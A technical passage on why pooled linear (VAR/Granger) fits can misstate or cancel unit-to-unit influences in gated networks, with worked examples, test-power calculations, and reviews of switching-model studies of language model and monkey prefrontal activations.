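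The least-squares coefficient of −0.21 predicts the target better than the time average of +0.32. The variance of the prediction error is 2.13 with −0.21, 2.67 with +0.32, and 2.22 if the source is ignored. Errors at strongly active steps are so large that reducing them improves the overall fit, even though predictions get worse at the more common quiet steps. As a result, −0.21 has the wrong sign as an estimate of how the source usually affects the target.

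### Reversal without any negative influence

With a single source and no intercept, a coefficient can be negative only if the source's influence is negative in at least one regime, but with two correlated sources, a source's coefficient can be negative even if its influence is not negative in any regime.

Suppose unit $j$ influences the target with strength 1 in regime one, which fills 10% of the recording, and not at all in regime two. Unit $k$ has no influence in either regime. Their correlation is 0.9 in both regimes. Unit $j$'s standard deviation is 1 in both regimes, while unit $k$'s is 1 in regime one and 0.4 in regime two. In an LSTM, $k$'s output gate could cause this change by falling from nearly 1 to 0.4.

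The covariance matrices of $(j,k)$ in the two regimes are

$$\Gamma_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Gamma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.36 \\ 0.36 & 0.16 \end{pmatrix},$$

and their weighted average is

$$0.1\,\Gamma_1 + 0.9\,\Gamma_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.414 \\ 0.414 & 0.244 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The target's covariance with $j$ is $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$, and its covariance with $k$ is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Solving for the two coefficients gives

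$$a_j^* = \frac{0.1 \times 0.244 - 0.09 \times 0.414}{0.244 - 0.414^2} \approx -0.18, \qquad a_k^* = \frac{0.09 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 0.414}{0.244 - 0.414^2} \approx +0.67 .$$

So $j$, which excites the target, gets a negative coefficient, and $k$, which has no effect on it, gets a large positive one. Without $k$ in the model, $j$'s coefficient would have been 0.10, the correct time average.

The fit gives $k$ a positive coefficient because $k$ helps indicate the regime. When $k$ is about as large as $j$, the network is probably in regime one, where $j$ affects the target. When $k$ is much smaller, the network is probably in regime two, where $j$ has no effect. A large coefficient on $k$ therefore makes the predictions larger in regime one than in regime two. In regime two, $k$ still moves by 0.36 on average for each unit of $j$, which would make the predictions too large, but the negative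 coefficient on $j$ offsets most of this effect. When $j$ rises by 1 and $k$ changes by its usual amount, the prediction rises by 0.43 in regime one and by 0.06 in regime two. In a fit that uses $j$ without $k$, it rises by 0.10 in both. Including $k$ increases the explained variance from 0.9% to 3.9%.

A smaller change in $k$'s variability is enough to cause the reversal:

| Standard deviation of $k$ in regime two | Coefficient of $j$ | Coefficient of $k$ |
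|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | −0.18 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | −0.13 | 0.89 |

When $k$ varies equally in both regimes, the fit returns the time averages of both influences. The coefficient of $j$ turns negative once $k$'s standard deviation in regime two falls below about 0.78. For the sign to change, the correlation must also be strong, above about 0.73 when that standard deviation is 0.4. At a correlation of 0.5, the coefficients are +0.07 for $j$ and +0.14 for $k$, so $j$'s sign is right, but $k$ still appears to have the stronger influence.

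### Contamination bias

Economists call one of these two errors contamination bias. In *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024) study regressions that estimate the effects of several treatments at once, with controls for group differences. They show that even if treatment is as good as random within each group, the coefficient on one treatment generally includes the effects of the others.

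One example is a simplified version of Project STAR, an American trial that randomly assigned pupils to a small class, a regular class with a full-time teaching aide, or a regular class without one. The example has two schools of equal size. The first puts 5% of its pupils in small classes and 45% in classes with an aide, and the second puts 45% in each. Small classes have no effect on achievement in either school. An aide has no effect in the first school and raises achievement by 1 in the second. A regression with a school indicator gives an estimated small-class effect of −0.47.

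The error arises because the two treatments have different correlations in the two schools, about −0.2 in the first and −0.8 in the second, but the regression adjusts one treatment for the other with a single slope. That slope is wrong in both schools, so within each school the adjusted small-class variable still predicts who has an aide.

The same reasoning applies to a VAR if the treatments are the lagged activations of the source units and the groups are the regimes. Let $\tilde k$ be the part of $k$ that $j$ can't linearly predict over the whole recording. With regimes $g$ that fill shares $p_g$, the coefficient of $k$ is

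$$a_k^* = \sum_g p_g\,\frac{E[\tilde k\,k \mid g]}{E[\tilde k^2]}\,a_k(g) + \sum_g p_g\,\frac{E[\tilde k\,j \mid g]}{E[\tilde k^2]}\,a_j(g) .$$

The first sum averages $k$'s own influences with weights that add up to one. The second sum is the contamination. Its weights add up to zero, so some are negative unless they are all zero. Swapping $j$ and $k$ gives the coefficient of $j$. In the example with two correlated units, $j$'s influences enter the two coefficients with these weights:

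| | Regime one | Regime two |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the coefficient of $j$ | −0.18 | 1.18 |
| Weight in the coefficient of $k$ | 0.67 | −0.67 |

Since $j$'s influence is 1 in regime one and 0 in regime two, the coefficients on $j$ and $k$ are −0.18 and 0.67. If $j$ instead acted only in regime two, its coefficient would be 1.18, larger than its influence at any step, and $k$ would appear to inhibit the target, with a coefficient of −0.67. If $j$ had an influence of 1 in both regimes, the coefficients would be 1 and 0, both correct.

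Strictly speaking, only $k$'s coefficient is contaminated. The coefficient of $j$ is negative because $j$'s own influence in regime one has a negative weight, and $k$ has no effect that could contaminate it. As Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note, the weights on a treatment's own effects can't be negative when the treatments exclude one another and the controls fully capture how the chance of treatment varies, but they can be when treatments are continuous or can occur together. Activations are continuous, and many units are active at once, so a VAR can have both contamination and negative weights on a unit's own effects.

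Separate intercepts for each regime don't help here, because both units average zero in both regimes. Letting the slopes differ as well fixes the problem. One of the paper's solutions is to multiply each treatment by the controls and add the products to the regression, which for a VAR means fitting a separate coefficient for each regime.

Contamination disappears if the other treatment has the same effect in every group, or if the treatments are independent of each other within each group. In a VAR, contamination of $k$'s coefficient by $j$ therefore requires both $j$'s influence and the average change in $k$ per unit of $j$ to differ between regimes. In the example, that slope is 0.9 in regime one and 0.36 in regime two.

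With many regimes, contamination can also be small if the differences in influence are unrelated to the weights, because positive and negative errors then offset each other. This might happen in a network with 27 regimes, like Foerster and colleagues'. But gates that respond to the same inputs could change $j$'s influence and $k$'s activity together, and the errors would then add up.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked for contamination in nine published applications. They found statistically significant bias, large enough to matter, in two of three observational studies of racial disparities, and no evidence of it in six randomised trials. In the Project STAR data, effects differed between schools, but the bias was small because the contamination weights varied little. Recorded activations resemble the observational studies more closely than the trials, since nothing keeps the relation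 between two units the same in every regime. This similarity is a reason to check for contamination in a VAR, but it doesn't show how common or how large contamination is in networks.

If the regimes are known, a researcher can compute the weights before looking at the target and use them to bound the error, because the weights depend only on the source units' variances and covariances. With weights of ±0.67, for instance, if $j$'s influence differs by at most 0.2 between the two regimes, $k$'s coefficient can change by at most about 0.13.

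### How long a recording the Granger test needs

With one lag, the Granger test checks whether the pooled coefficient differs from zero. Its power, the probability of detecting a real link, reaches 80% at the 5% significance level when the true coefficient is about 2.8 standard errors from zero.

In the shrinkage example, the coefficient is 0.08 and the variance of the prediction error is 1.058. The usual standard error after $T$ steps is $\sqrt{1.058/T}$, so the coefficient equals 2.8 standard errors at $T \approx 1{,}300$. This standard error is too small, as it is with random coefficients. The corrected one is $\sqrt{1.173/T}$, which raises the number of steps needed to about 1,440.

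If the researcher knows when the gate is open and tests only those steps, the influence is 0.8 and about 17 open steps give 80% power. A recording of about 170 steps contains that many. A pooled test on the same 170 steps has about 18% power. Its estimate is significant only if the absolute value exceeds about 0.155, so a significant positive estimate is at least about twice the average influence of 0.08, though still far below 0.8.

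The less often the gate opens, the more steps a pooled test needs relative to a within-regime test. If the gate is open on a fraction $p$ of steps, the required recording length grows with $1/p^2$ for the pooled test but only with $1/p$ for the within-regime test. When the gate is open on 1% of steps, the pooled test needs more than 120,000 steps and the within-regime test needs about 1,700.

Testing more lags also lowers the power. If the influence exists only at lag one but the researcher tests 20 lags jointly, the pooled test needs about 3,500 steps.

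Mapping a network also requires many tests. With 100 units there are 9,900 ordered pairs, and testing each at the 5% level would flag about 495 by chance even if no unit influenced any other. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 4.56. Detecting the shrunken link then takes about 4,800 to 5,350 steps. A recording long enough for 80% power on a single pair has only about 4% power after the correction. For a layer of 768 units, with 589,056 pairs, the requirement rises to between 6,350 and 7,050 steps, so most of the increase in recording length comes with the first few thousand pairs.

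A within-regime test needs about 60 open steps to meet the corrected threshold, even if the researcher tests both regimes. But a VAR with 100 units and one lag has 100 coefficients on past activations in each equation, and it can't be fit to 60 steps. Each coefficient adds about one step to the requirement, so the test needs roughly 160 open steps, or 1,600 recorded steps if the open regime fills 10% of the recording. That is still about a third of what the pooled test needs. With 20 lags, each equation has 2,000 coefficients, and the same regime would require more than 20,000 recorded steps. In that case the pooled fit has the advantage of using every step.

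Correlated units increase all these figures. If the other units can predict 90% of a source's variance, only a tenth is left to identify the coefficient, so both pooled and within-regime tests need about ten times as many steps.

Some of the misleading coefficients can be detected with far less data than the real link in the shrinkage example. For an influence that is positive 70% of the time, the test detects the coefficient of −0.21 with 80% power after about 200 to 450 steps. It detects the false link from $k$, which has a coefficient of 0.67, with the same power after about 250 to 320 steps. Longer recordings make both look more certain because the estimates converge to these values.

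When two regimes cancel exactly, as with the opposed heads, no recording is long enough for a fixed-coefficient fit to detect the influence. If a coin toss at each step decides whether the influence is +0.8 or −0.8, a test with the usual standard errors rejects the hypothesis of no influence about 14% of the time at a nominal 5% level, whatever the length of the recording. The incorrect standard errors cause the extra rejections, and the sign of the "significant" coefficient is random. With corrected standard errors the rate is 5%, the same as for two unconnected units.

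If the split is 51 to 49 instead, the coefficient is 0.016, and detecting it takes about 50,000 to 90,000 steps. Language model researchers can easily record that many tokens, and they would then find a statistically significant positive link of 0.016 between two units whose actual influence always has a magnitude of 0.8.

### What a null result allows a researcher to conclude

A null result from a pooled Granger test means the data don't show that the source's past improves a linear prediction with constant coefficients. Any stronger conclusion depends on the width of the confidence interval and on assumptions about the regimes.

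If the estimated coefficient is zero in a recording of 10,000 steps, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to +0.02. When the source units' variances and covariances are the same in every regime, the coefficient is the influence averaged over time. If the influence is also never negative, an influence of 0.8 could be present on at most about 2.5% of steps. This is a much stronger result than a nonsignificant test on 170 steps.

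The bound weakens if the source varies less while the gate is open. If its variance is then a quarter of its closed-gate variance, the source could have an influence of 0.8 on about 9% of steps without the fitted coefficient exceeding 0.02.

The pooled coefficient can be zero even when a unit influences the target. If the influence can change sign, influences of any size can cancel. The coefficient can also be zero when every influence is positive or zero. In the example with two correlated units, $j$'s coefficient is exactly zero if $k$ has a standard deviation of about 0.78 in regime two, even though $j$ influences the target with strength 1 on a tenth of the steps. The pooled test would miss $j$ at any sample size and, given enough data, would report a link from $k$.

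A null result also does not show that the source's past carries no information about the target. Elvira's definition of Granger causality refers to the best prediction, which need not be linear. When the influence alternates between +0.8 and −0.8 in long regimes, a nonlinear method could infer the current sign from recent steps and use it to predict the next step. Even when the sign changes at random at every step, the target varies more after the source is strongly active than after it is quiet. In this example, the squared activations of the source and target have a correlation of 0.39, although the activations themselves are uncorrelated.

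## What linear and switching fits to working networks have found

No published study appears to have fit a VAR to the units of an LSTM, a GRU or an attention layer, or run a Granger test on them, and then compared the result with the influences given by the network's equations. The nearest evidence comes from a Granger analysis of a simulated brain circuit, switching linear models of language model activations, and recordings from monkeys' prefrontal cortex.

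### A decision network with known wiring

Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024), in *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity...*, ran Granger tests on every unit of a network whose wiring they knew. The network simulates a choice between left and right with six units, each representing the average activity of a group of neurons. Two sensorimotor units take in the evidence for each side and compete, two motor units carry out the choice, one unit inhibits, and one tracks uncertainty. The units respond nonlinearly and the network can settle into any of several stable states, but it has no LSTM-type gates.

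They simulated 2,000 trials at each difficulty level and separated correct choices from errors. They ran the tests in sliding windows of 75 to 400 ms, aligned to either the start of the stimulus or the decision. The activity was sampled every 5 ms, so a 100 ms window holds about 20 samples per trial. The fit did not work in windows shorter than 75 ms.

The links differed between correct and error trials. In hard trials, about half a second after the stimulus began, the Granger strength between the inhibitory and uncertainty units was below 0.5 on correct trials and about 1.9 on errors. Adding the source's past therefore cut the prediction error variance by a factor of less than 1.7 on correct trials and about 6.7 on errors. Both units also had links to the two sensorimotor units. These links were stronger to the unit on the losing side, which was the left unit on correct trials and the right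 unit on errors. A single fit to all trials would have blurred that pattern.

These links did not appear in windows longer than 100 ms or on easier trials. Other links appeared around the moment of decision. The right sensorimotor unit had links to the left one and to the right motor unit only on correct trials, and the inhibitory unit had a link to the left sensorimotor unit only on errors. When Asadpour and Wong-Lin combined the links from both outcomes and both alignments, they recovered most of the original wiring. Some links were spurious, mostly where one unit acts on another through a third, and they missed some real links because the units involved were barely active.

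These results fit the idea that a pooled linear model misses intermittent influences. The inhibitory and uncertainty units are active only briefly, so a long window dilutes their effect, just as pooling dilutes the effect of a gate that rarely opens. But the study doesn't isolate that explanation. Longer windows also contain larger drifts in average activity. Sorting trials by outcome uses information from after the window, which can create an association between the competing units. The 50 ms moving average used to smooth the data also makes neighbouring samples share 90% of their input, which blurs the timing a Granger test relies on.

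The study also can't show whether any influence reversed sign. Granger strength is never negative, and Asadpour and Wong-Lin compare the presence of links with the wiring diagram, but not signed coefficients with the true influences. They leave tests on deep and recurrent networks to future work.

### Four linear maps for language model reasoning

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded activations from eight language models, which use attention, as they worked through questions step by step. They kept one activation vector per sentence, taken from the final layer at the end of the sentence. This gave about 9,800 sequences and 40,000 transitions from one sentence to the next.

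A single linear map from each vector to the next explained about 51% of the variance ($R^2 \approx 0.51$). Its errors formed several clusters, so Carson and Reisizadeh fit a switching linear model with four regimes, each with its own matrix, constant offset and noise covariance. The switching model reached an $R^2$ of about 0.68 on held-out sequences.

The number of regimes is not the only difference between those two models. The switching model's matrices act only within 40 directions of the activation space, which hold about half of the variance. A second set of held-out results allows a closer comparison:

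| Model | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| One matrix, all directions | 0.51 |
| One matrix, 40 directions | 0.58 |
| Four matrices, all directions | 0.60 |
| Four matrices, 40 directions | 0.74 |
| Four offsets, no fitted matrix | 0.35 |

When both models use 40 directions, going from one regime to four raises $R^2$ from 0.58 to 0.74, removing 38% of the unexplained variance. The restriction to 40 directions therefore accounts for part of the gap between the simplest model and the best one. Without the restriction, four matrices do little better than a single matrix in 40 directions. Carson and Reisizadeh attribute this to overfitting or noise in the high-dimensional fit, which would also be a concern for anyone fitting separate regimes to every unit in a layer.

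The results don't include a model with one fitted matrix and four offsets, so some of the gain from 0.58 to 0.74 could come from average activations that differ between regimes. These differences add between-regime terms to a pooled coefficient even when every influence is constant. The model without a fitted matrix only adds an offset to the previous vector, so its low score shows that the matrix matters, but not that it has to change between regimes.

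The regimes may also partly reflect differences between the eight language models. A switching model fit to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics problems scored 0.73 in that same setting, 0.65 on Llama-2-70B with a different kind of question, and 0.48 on Mistral-7B with the same mathematics problems. A single map for all eight models would therefore average over models as well as over the regimes within each one.

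Carson and Reisizadeh's second experiment avoids this problem because it reports results for each model separately. They recorded Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B over about 50 sentences at a time, while some prompts nudged the models towards misinformation. A three-regime model predicted the next vector with an $R^2$ of 0.72 and 0.69 respectively. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the linear baseline, about 0.45 in the text but 0.35 and 0.33 in the results table. The switching model did much better either way.

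In both experiments, each regression predicts a layer's activations from the same layer's earlier activations, so the matrices don't measure the direct influence of one unit on another.

### Adding regimes, swapping them and shuffling the sentences

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, tested their regimes more thoroughly. They compared base language models with versions trained further for step-by-step reasoning, using four pairs from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, three sets of mathematics problems and one set of general knowledge questions. They too kept one vector per sentence. Before fitting, they passed the vectors through a small trained encoder network that places neighbouring sentences close together in a low-dimensional space.

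As the number of regimes increased from one, the gain in $R^2$ over a single linear autoregression grew over the first few regimes and then tapered off. In three of the pairs of base and reasoning models, the final gain on two of the mathematics sets was between 0.035 and 0.116, smaller than in Carson and Reisizadeh's data. The base model had the larger gain in all six comparisons. Further training for reasoning made the switching between regimes more sharply patterned, but it reduced the accuracy lost by using a single linear map.

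In the same comparisons, a regime lasted about 2 to 6 sentences on average in the base models and 3 to 8 in the reasoning versions. If those durations are right, the regime at one sentence is strongly related to the activations at the sentence before. When the two are related, a pooled coefficient differs from the time average of the influences.

The regimes also correspond to recognisable kinds of text. Harrasse and colleagues had a language model label each sentence by its role in the reasoning. In the smallest reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work.

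Their state-swap test keeps every regime's fitted matrix and offset but assigns them to the wrong regimes. They averaged the result over 50 random reassignments. Prediction got substantially worse in every model and on every set of questions, more so in late layers, so the fitted maps are not interchangeable. But because the test moves the offsets along with the matrices, it doesn't show whether the maps differ in the influences they contain or only in the average activation they predict.

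The shuffled-sentence control put each sequence's sentences in random order and refit the models. The switching model's gain over a linear autoregression went from positive to negative in every case, with values from −0.047 to −0.437. The gain therefore depends on the order of the activation vectors. But shuffling destroys every kind of dependence over time, including the kind that a single fixed matrix would create. A stricter control would fit a switching model to sequences simulated from the fitted one-regime model and measure its apparent gain. Those sequences would have a realistic order but only one set of influences.

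Harrasse and colleagues also intervened on the networks. While a base model was writing, they periodically pushed its activations towards the regime that the reasoning version would most likely enter next. They used problems that the base model had failed all eight times, and with the push, it solved between 22% and 60% of them at least once in eight new attempts. Comparing this with a baseline of zero exaggerates the effect. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 43% chance of failing eight attempts in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight, even without the push. A fresh set of attempts without the push would give a fair baseline. Even a gain over that baseline would show only that the push affects the answers, not which units influence which.

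### Extra parameters and labels inferred from the data

The extra coefficients in a four-regime model are unlikely to explain Carson and Reisizadeh's gain, although a model with more coefficients always fits its own data at least as well. Each of the 40 regression equations has 41 coefficients with one regime and 164 with four. With 40,000 transitions, 123 useless extra coefficients would reduce the unexplained variance by only about 0.3%. The reported scores also come from held-out sequences.

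The regime labels are a greater concern because nobody observes them. Both groups infer the labels from the activations, using fitting procedures that draw on the whole sequence, including what comes after the sentence in question. If the same labels enter the prediction, they carry information about the value the model is supposed to predict.

Using the target to assign regime labels can inflate $R^2$ even when the system has no regimes. Suppose a linear fit explains 51% of a target's variance and the rest is Gaussian noise. An analyst labels each step by whether the target landed above or below its prediction, then gives each label its own offset. The offsets absorb 64% of the noise variance, raising $R^2$ from 0.51 to 0.82. These artificial regimes would even pass a state-swap test, since exchanging the two offsets lowers $R^2$ to about −0.43.

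When there are many directions to predict, a few labels can remove only a much smaller share of the error variance. Four labels based on the signs of the error in two directions remove 64% of the variance in those two directions and none in the others. If all 40 directions had equal error variance, that would be 3% of the total. To account for the full 38% reduction in Carson and Reisizadeh's results, the two directions would have to contain about 60% of the error variance. Labels that use future values could therefore explain part of the gain, but could explain all of it only if the errors are concentrated in very few directions.

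Carson and Reisizadeh's scores may or may not have this problem. They define the label probabilities used for prediction as depending only on sentences up to the present one, but they say they compute them with the forward-backward algorithm, which in their appendix uses the whole sequence. The difference matters because their main data have only about four transitions per sequence, so there is little past from which to infer a regime.

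Their misinformation experiment gives another reason for doubt. They trained a GRU to predict the next vector, and it scored 0.46 to 0.48 in the paper's table and 0.57 to 0.58 in its text, both well below the switching model's 0.69 to 0.72. The GRU predicts from past vectors only, but it can in principle learn to track the regime. If the regimes were easy to recognise from the past, a well-trained GRU should have come closer. Poor training would also explain the gap.

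The negative gain on shuffled sentences is evidence against labels that simply follow the outcome. A switching model can always match a single linear fit by using the same map in every regime, so a negative gain means that the labels made prediction worse. That would be surprising if any label that happened to fit the next value raised the score. However, Harrasse and colleagues inferred the labels from whole sequences, so the positive gains may still be somewhat inflated.

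They also checked whether the encoder's training, which favours similarity between neighbouring sentences, might create lasting regimes by itself. When they retrained the encoder on pairs of non-neighbouring sentences, the differences between base and reasoning models remained in all 12 combinations of model and question set. Removing the fitting procedure's built-in preference about regime transitions changed almost nothing.

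Curvature is harder to rule out. The encoder's training scales its output vectors to unit length, so they lie on a curved surface. Several flat approximations describe movement along a curved surface better than one does, even if a single smooth rule governs the movement. Networks produce curvature with or without gates. The GRU trained on Yelp reviews showed this kind of gradual change, as words recovered their usual effect over several steps after "not".

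The number of regimes also need not equal the number of distinct influences. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a regime can be split into identical copies without changing the probability of any data, so no amount of data can show that the copies are redundant. Penalties for extra parameters discourage such splits but don't provide a way to detect them with certainty.

### Better prediction and cancelled links

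Even if all these checks came out well and the gain in prediction were entirely real, the gain wouldn't show that any link had cancelled, because a pooled fit loses accuracy whenever influences differ between regimes, even if they have the same sign.

Take a source with mean 0 and variance 1, a target with noise of variance 1, and two regimes that each fill half the recording and are unrelated to the source. The table compares one linear fit with two fits, one per regime, in three different systems:

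| Influence in the two regimes | Offset in the two regimes | Pooled coefficient | Error variance, one fit | Error variance, two fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 and −0.4 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 and −0.4 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 1.00 |

Fitting each regime separately reduces the error variance by the same amount in all three systems. In the pooled fit, the influence cancels only in the system with strengths of 0.4 and −0.4. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.1, the pooled coefficient has the right sign and equals the time average. With a constant strength of 0.5, the pooled coefficient is exactly right at every step, and the reduction in error variance comes entirely from the offsets.

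To find a cancelled link, a researcher would have to find a matrix entry that is clearly positive in one regime, clearly negative in another, and near zero in the pooled fit. Neither study of language models reports such a comparison. It would also be hard to interpret with their matrices, which relate directions in a reduced space. Each direction mixes many units, so a sign change in the link between two directions needn't mean that the link between any two units changed sign.

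The gains still indicate how well a fixed-coefficient model predicts. In Harrasse and colleagues' data, a single linear map comes within 0.12 of the switching model's $R^2$. Because $R^2$ adds up the errors over all the predicted values, an influence that changed sign in only a few connections might hardly affect it. Coefficients for particular pairs can therefore be badly misleading even when the overall gain is small, and a large gain doesn't imply that any of them are.

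### Changing inputs or changing influences

A switching model can predict well even when the influences between units never change. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, found a similar ambiguity in brain recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys watched a cloud of moving, coloured dots for 750 ms. A cue told them whether to report the direction of motion or the colour, and they had to ignore the other.

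They described the activity with a linear model of the form

$$x_t = A x_{t-1} + B u_t ,$$

where $x_t$ is a vector that summarises the neurons' activity, $u_t$ contains the inferred motion and colour signals, $A$ describes how activity carries over and $B$ describes how the signals enter. They then fit the two contexts jointly, under different restrictions. In one version only $A$ could differ between the motion context and the colour context. In another only $B$ could differ.

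The two versions fit the recordings equally well. Letting both matrices change did not improve the fit further, and keeping both fixed, so that only the starting activity could differ, made it substantially worse. At least one matrix therefore has to change with context, but the recordings don't determine whether it is $A$, the influence of the activity on itself. If only $B$ changes, the same $A$ is correct in both contexts, and a fixed-coefficient model that handled the inputs properly would not be averaging different values of $A$.

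The changes $B$ needed were modest. In the better-studied monkey, the signal the animal had to ignore was weaker than the relevant one by about 38% for motion and 22% for colour, with some change in direction. These differences are easy to miss in plots of the activity, where the input signals look much the same in both contexts. That similarity had led earlier researchers to favour a change in the recurrent dynamics, which $A$ describes.

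This comparison avoids the problem of inferring labels from the activity, because the experimenters set the context. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also scored each model on combinations of motion and colour that they had left out of the fit. The models explained only 27% of the variance, but the recordings were noisy and included neurons that rarely fired, and a more flexible model that could capture nonlinear dynamics did no better.

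They repeated the analysis on an artificial recurrent network trained for the same task. Its input connections were fixed, and a context signal moved it between two nearly linear ways of operating, so its effective $A$ changed while its $B$ did not. The model with a fixed $A$ and a changing $B$ still fit as well as the correct one. The goodness of fit therefore did not reveal the wrong mechanism, although other features of the fitted model suggested it, such as a very large number of dimensions and extreme amplification of small disturbances.

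Soldado-Magraner and colleagues distinguished the two explanations by simulating a brief pulse to the activity in each fitted model. If $A$ changed with context, pulses in several directions grew before dying out, but if only $B$ changed, they decayed without growing first. Such an experiment requires precise control over many neurons at once in a monkey, but only requires editing a few activations in an artificial network.

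In an LSTM or GRU, the equations show that gates change the influence of one hidden unit on another. The prefrontal results weaken the case for inferring such changes from a switching model's good fit, but they don't cast doubt on the equations. For Carson and Reisizadeh's language models, the input explanation corresponds roughly to the untested model with one matrix and four offsets.

### One linear operator over many delays

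There is also evidence that one linear model can predict a nonlinear network well if it uses enough of the past. Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), a method for comparing two networks' dynamics, uses this idea. As described in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025), the researcher stacks each activation vector with earlier ones, compresses the result to its main directions, and fits a single matrix that predicts the next step in those directions.

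The justification comes from Koopman theory, in which a nonlinear system becomes exactly linear when described by functions of its state instead of the state itself, although this may require infinitely many functions. The delayed copies serve as a finite selection of these functions. In practice the linear description is approximate and depends on how many delays and directions the researcher keeps.

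Adding lags to a fixed-coefficient model can fully make up for a changing influence when predicting activations. Suppose a unit alternately doubles and halves its value from one step to the next, with no noise, and the researcher records many runs from different starting values. With one lag, the least-squares coefficient is 0.8 and the fit explains 64% of the mean squared activation. With two lags, the coefficients are 0 and 1 and the fit is perfect, because the value always returns to what it was two steps earlier. But this model places all of the influence at lag two, although each value in the network depends directly only on the one before it, with a strength of 2 or 0.5.

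This works because the past reveals which influence comes next. If a coin toss determines at each step whether an influence is +0.8 or −0.8, no number of delays helps a linear fit. Many gates fall between these two cases because they depend partly on the network's recorded state and partly on new input.

The final step of DSA removes any remaining connection between the matrix entries and individual units. To compare two fitted matrices $A_x$ and $A_y$, the method searches over all rotations and reflections $C$ for the smallest distance

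$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_C \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert_F ,$$

where the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries. Take the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

In the first system, neither variable influences the other, while in the second, each influences the other with strength 0.4. A 45-degree rotation turns one system into the other, so the DSA distance between them is zero. This is useful for comparing whole networks, because two networks can carry out the same computation with differently arranged units, but it means DSA can't be used to determine whether unit A excites unit B.

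Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, used DSA to compare networks, a purpose it suits. They trained 72 recurrent networks under each of several training schedules, some of which began with parts of a larger task. With 33 delays spaced six steps apart, the fit reached back nearly 200 steps, and DSA ranked the networks by similarity in the order that their training predicted. Two measures that compare only the shape of the activity did not produce that order.

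They also applied DSA to 64 Mamba models per schedule, whose recurrent updates depend on the current input. Their results suggest that these models may learn simple tasks without changing their recurrent dynamics. However, the single operator fitted to each model averages over these updates, so two models could have similar operators and still differ in how one unit influences another for a given input.

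## Estimating influence separately for each gate state

### Checks on an existing fit

A researcher who has already fit a VAR can test it for changing influences before replacing it. The simplest check needs one recorded gate, such as the target unit's input gate. The researcher sorts the time steps by the gate's value, refits the regression separately on the top third and the bottom third, and compares the source's coefficient in the two fits. In the news example, the coefficients would be 0.8 and 0. Each fit needs its own intercept because average activations can shift with the gate.

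An interaction term does the same job with all the steps at once. For a source $x$, a target $y$ and a gate $g$, fit

$$y_t = c + b\,g_t + a\,x_{t-1} + d\,g_t x_{t-1} + e_t$$

with the other lagged units as further predictors. The estimated influence at gate value $g$ is $a + dg$, and a test of $d = 0$ is a test of whether it changes with the gate. Leaving out the term $b\,g_t$ can push shifts in the target's average into $d$.

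If nobody recorded the gates, the residuals still hold some evidence. Take the case in which a coin toss at each step makes the influence +0.8 or −0.8, so that the pooled coefficient is zero. Write the target as $y_t = 0.8\,s_t x_{t-1} + e_t$, where $s_t$ is +1 or −1 and the noise has variance 1. For a given source value, the average of $y_t$ is zero. Its variance is

$$E[y_t^2 \mid x_{t-1}] = 0.64\,x_{t-1}^2 + 1 ,$$

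because $s_t^2$ is always 1 and the cross-term averages to zero. The variance is 1 when the source is at 0, 1.64 when it is at 1 and 3.56 when it is at 2. Regressing the squared residuals on the squared source therefore gives a slope of 0.64. By the usual large-sample formula with robust standard errors, this test reaches 80% power after roughly 140 steps, while no recording is long enough for the Granger test.

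More generally, if the influence varies independently of the source and the noise variance is constant, the slope is the variance of the influence, so it can distinguish systems that a VAR can't. A constant influence of 0.08 and an influence of 0.8 on a tenth of the steps both give a coefficient of 0.08, but the slope is zero in the first system and 0.058 in the second. With several sources, the regression must also include the products of pairs of sources, since their influences may change together.

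The slope can mislead when a group of units becomes more active at once. Suppose the source and the target's noise both have variance 1 on half the steps and 4 on the other half, and the influence never changes. The slope is then about 0.12, which would suggest the influence has a standard deviation of 0.34. A positive slope is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show which influences occurred or when.

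### Regression with the gates recorded

The interaction model can also serve as the main estimator if the gates were recorded, but the analyst must choose which gates to include. With 100 source units and the target's own three LSTM gates, each equation has 404 coefficients. With the gates of all 100 units, it would have 30,401, so most recordings only have enough data for the first version.

The result is a straight line relating influence to gate value. Winkler (2026), in *State-Dependent Local Projections and Vector Autoregressions*, studies what such a line means in economics, where the source is a shock and an earlier state of the economy takes the place of the gate. If the shock is independent of that state and of everything else that affects the outcome, the interaction coefficient is the slope of a line fitted to the shock's average effect as a function of the state, whatever process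 generated the data. A positive coefficient then means that the effect tends to be larger when the state is higher.

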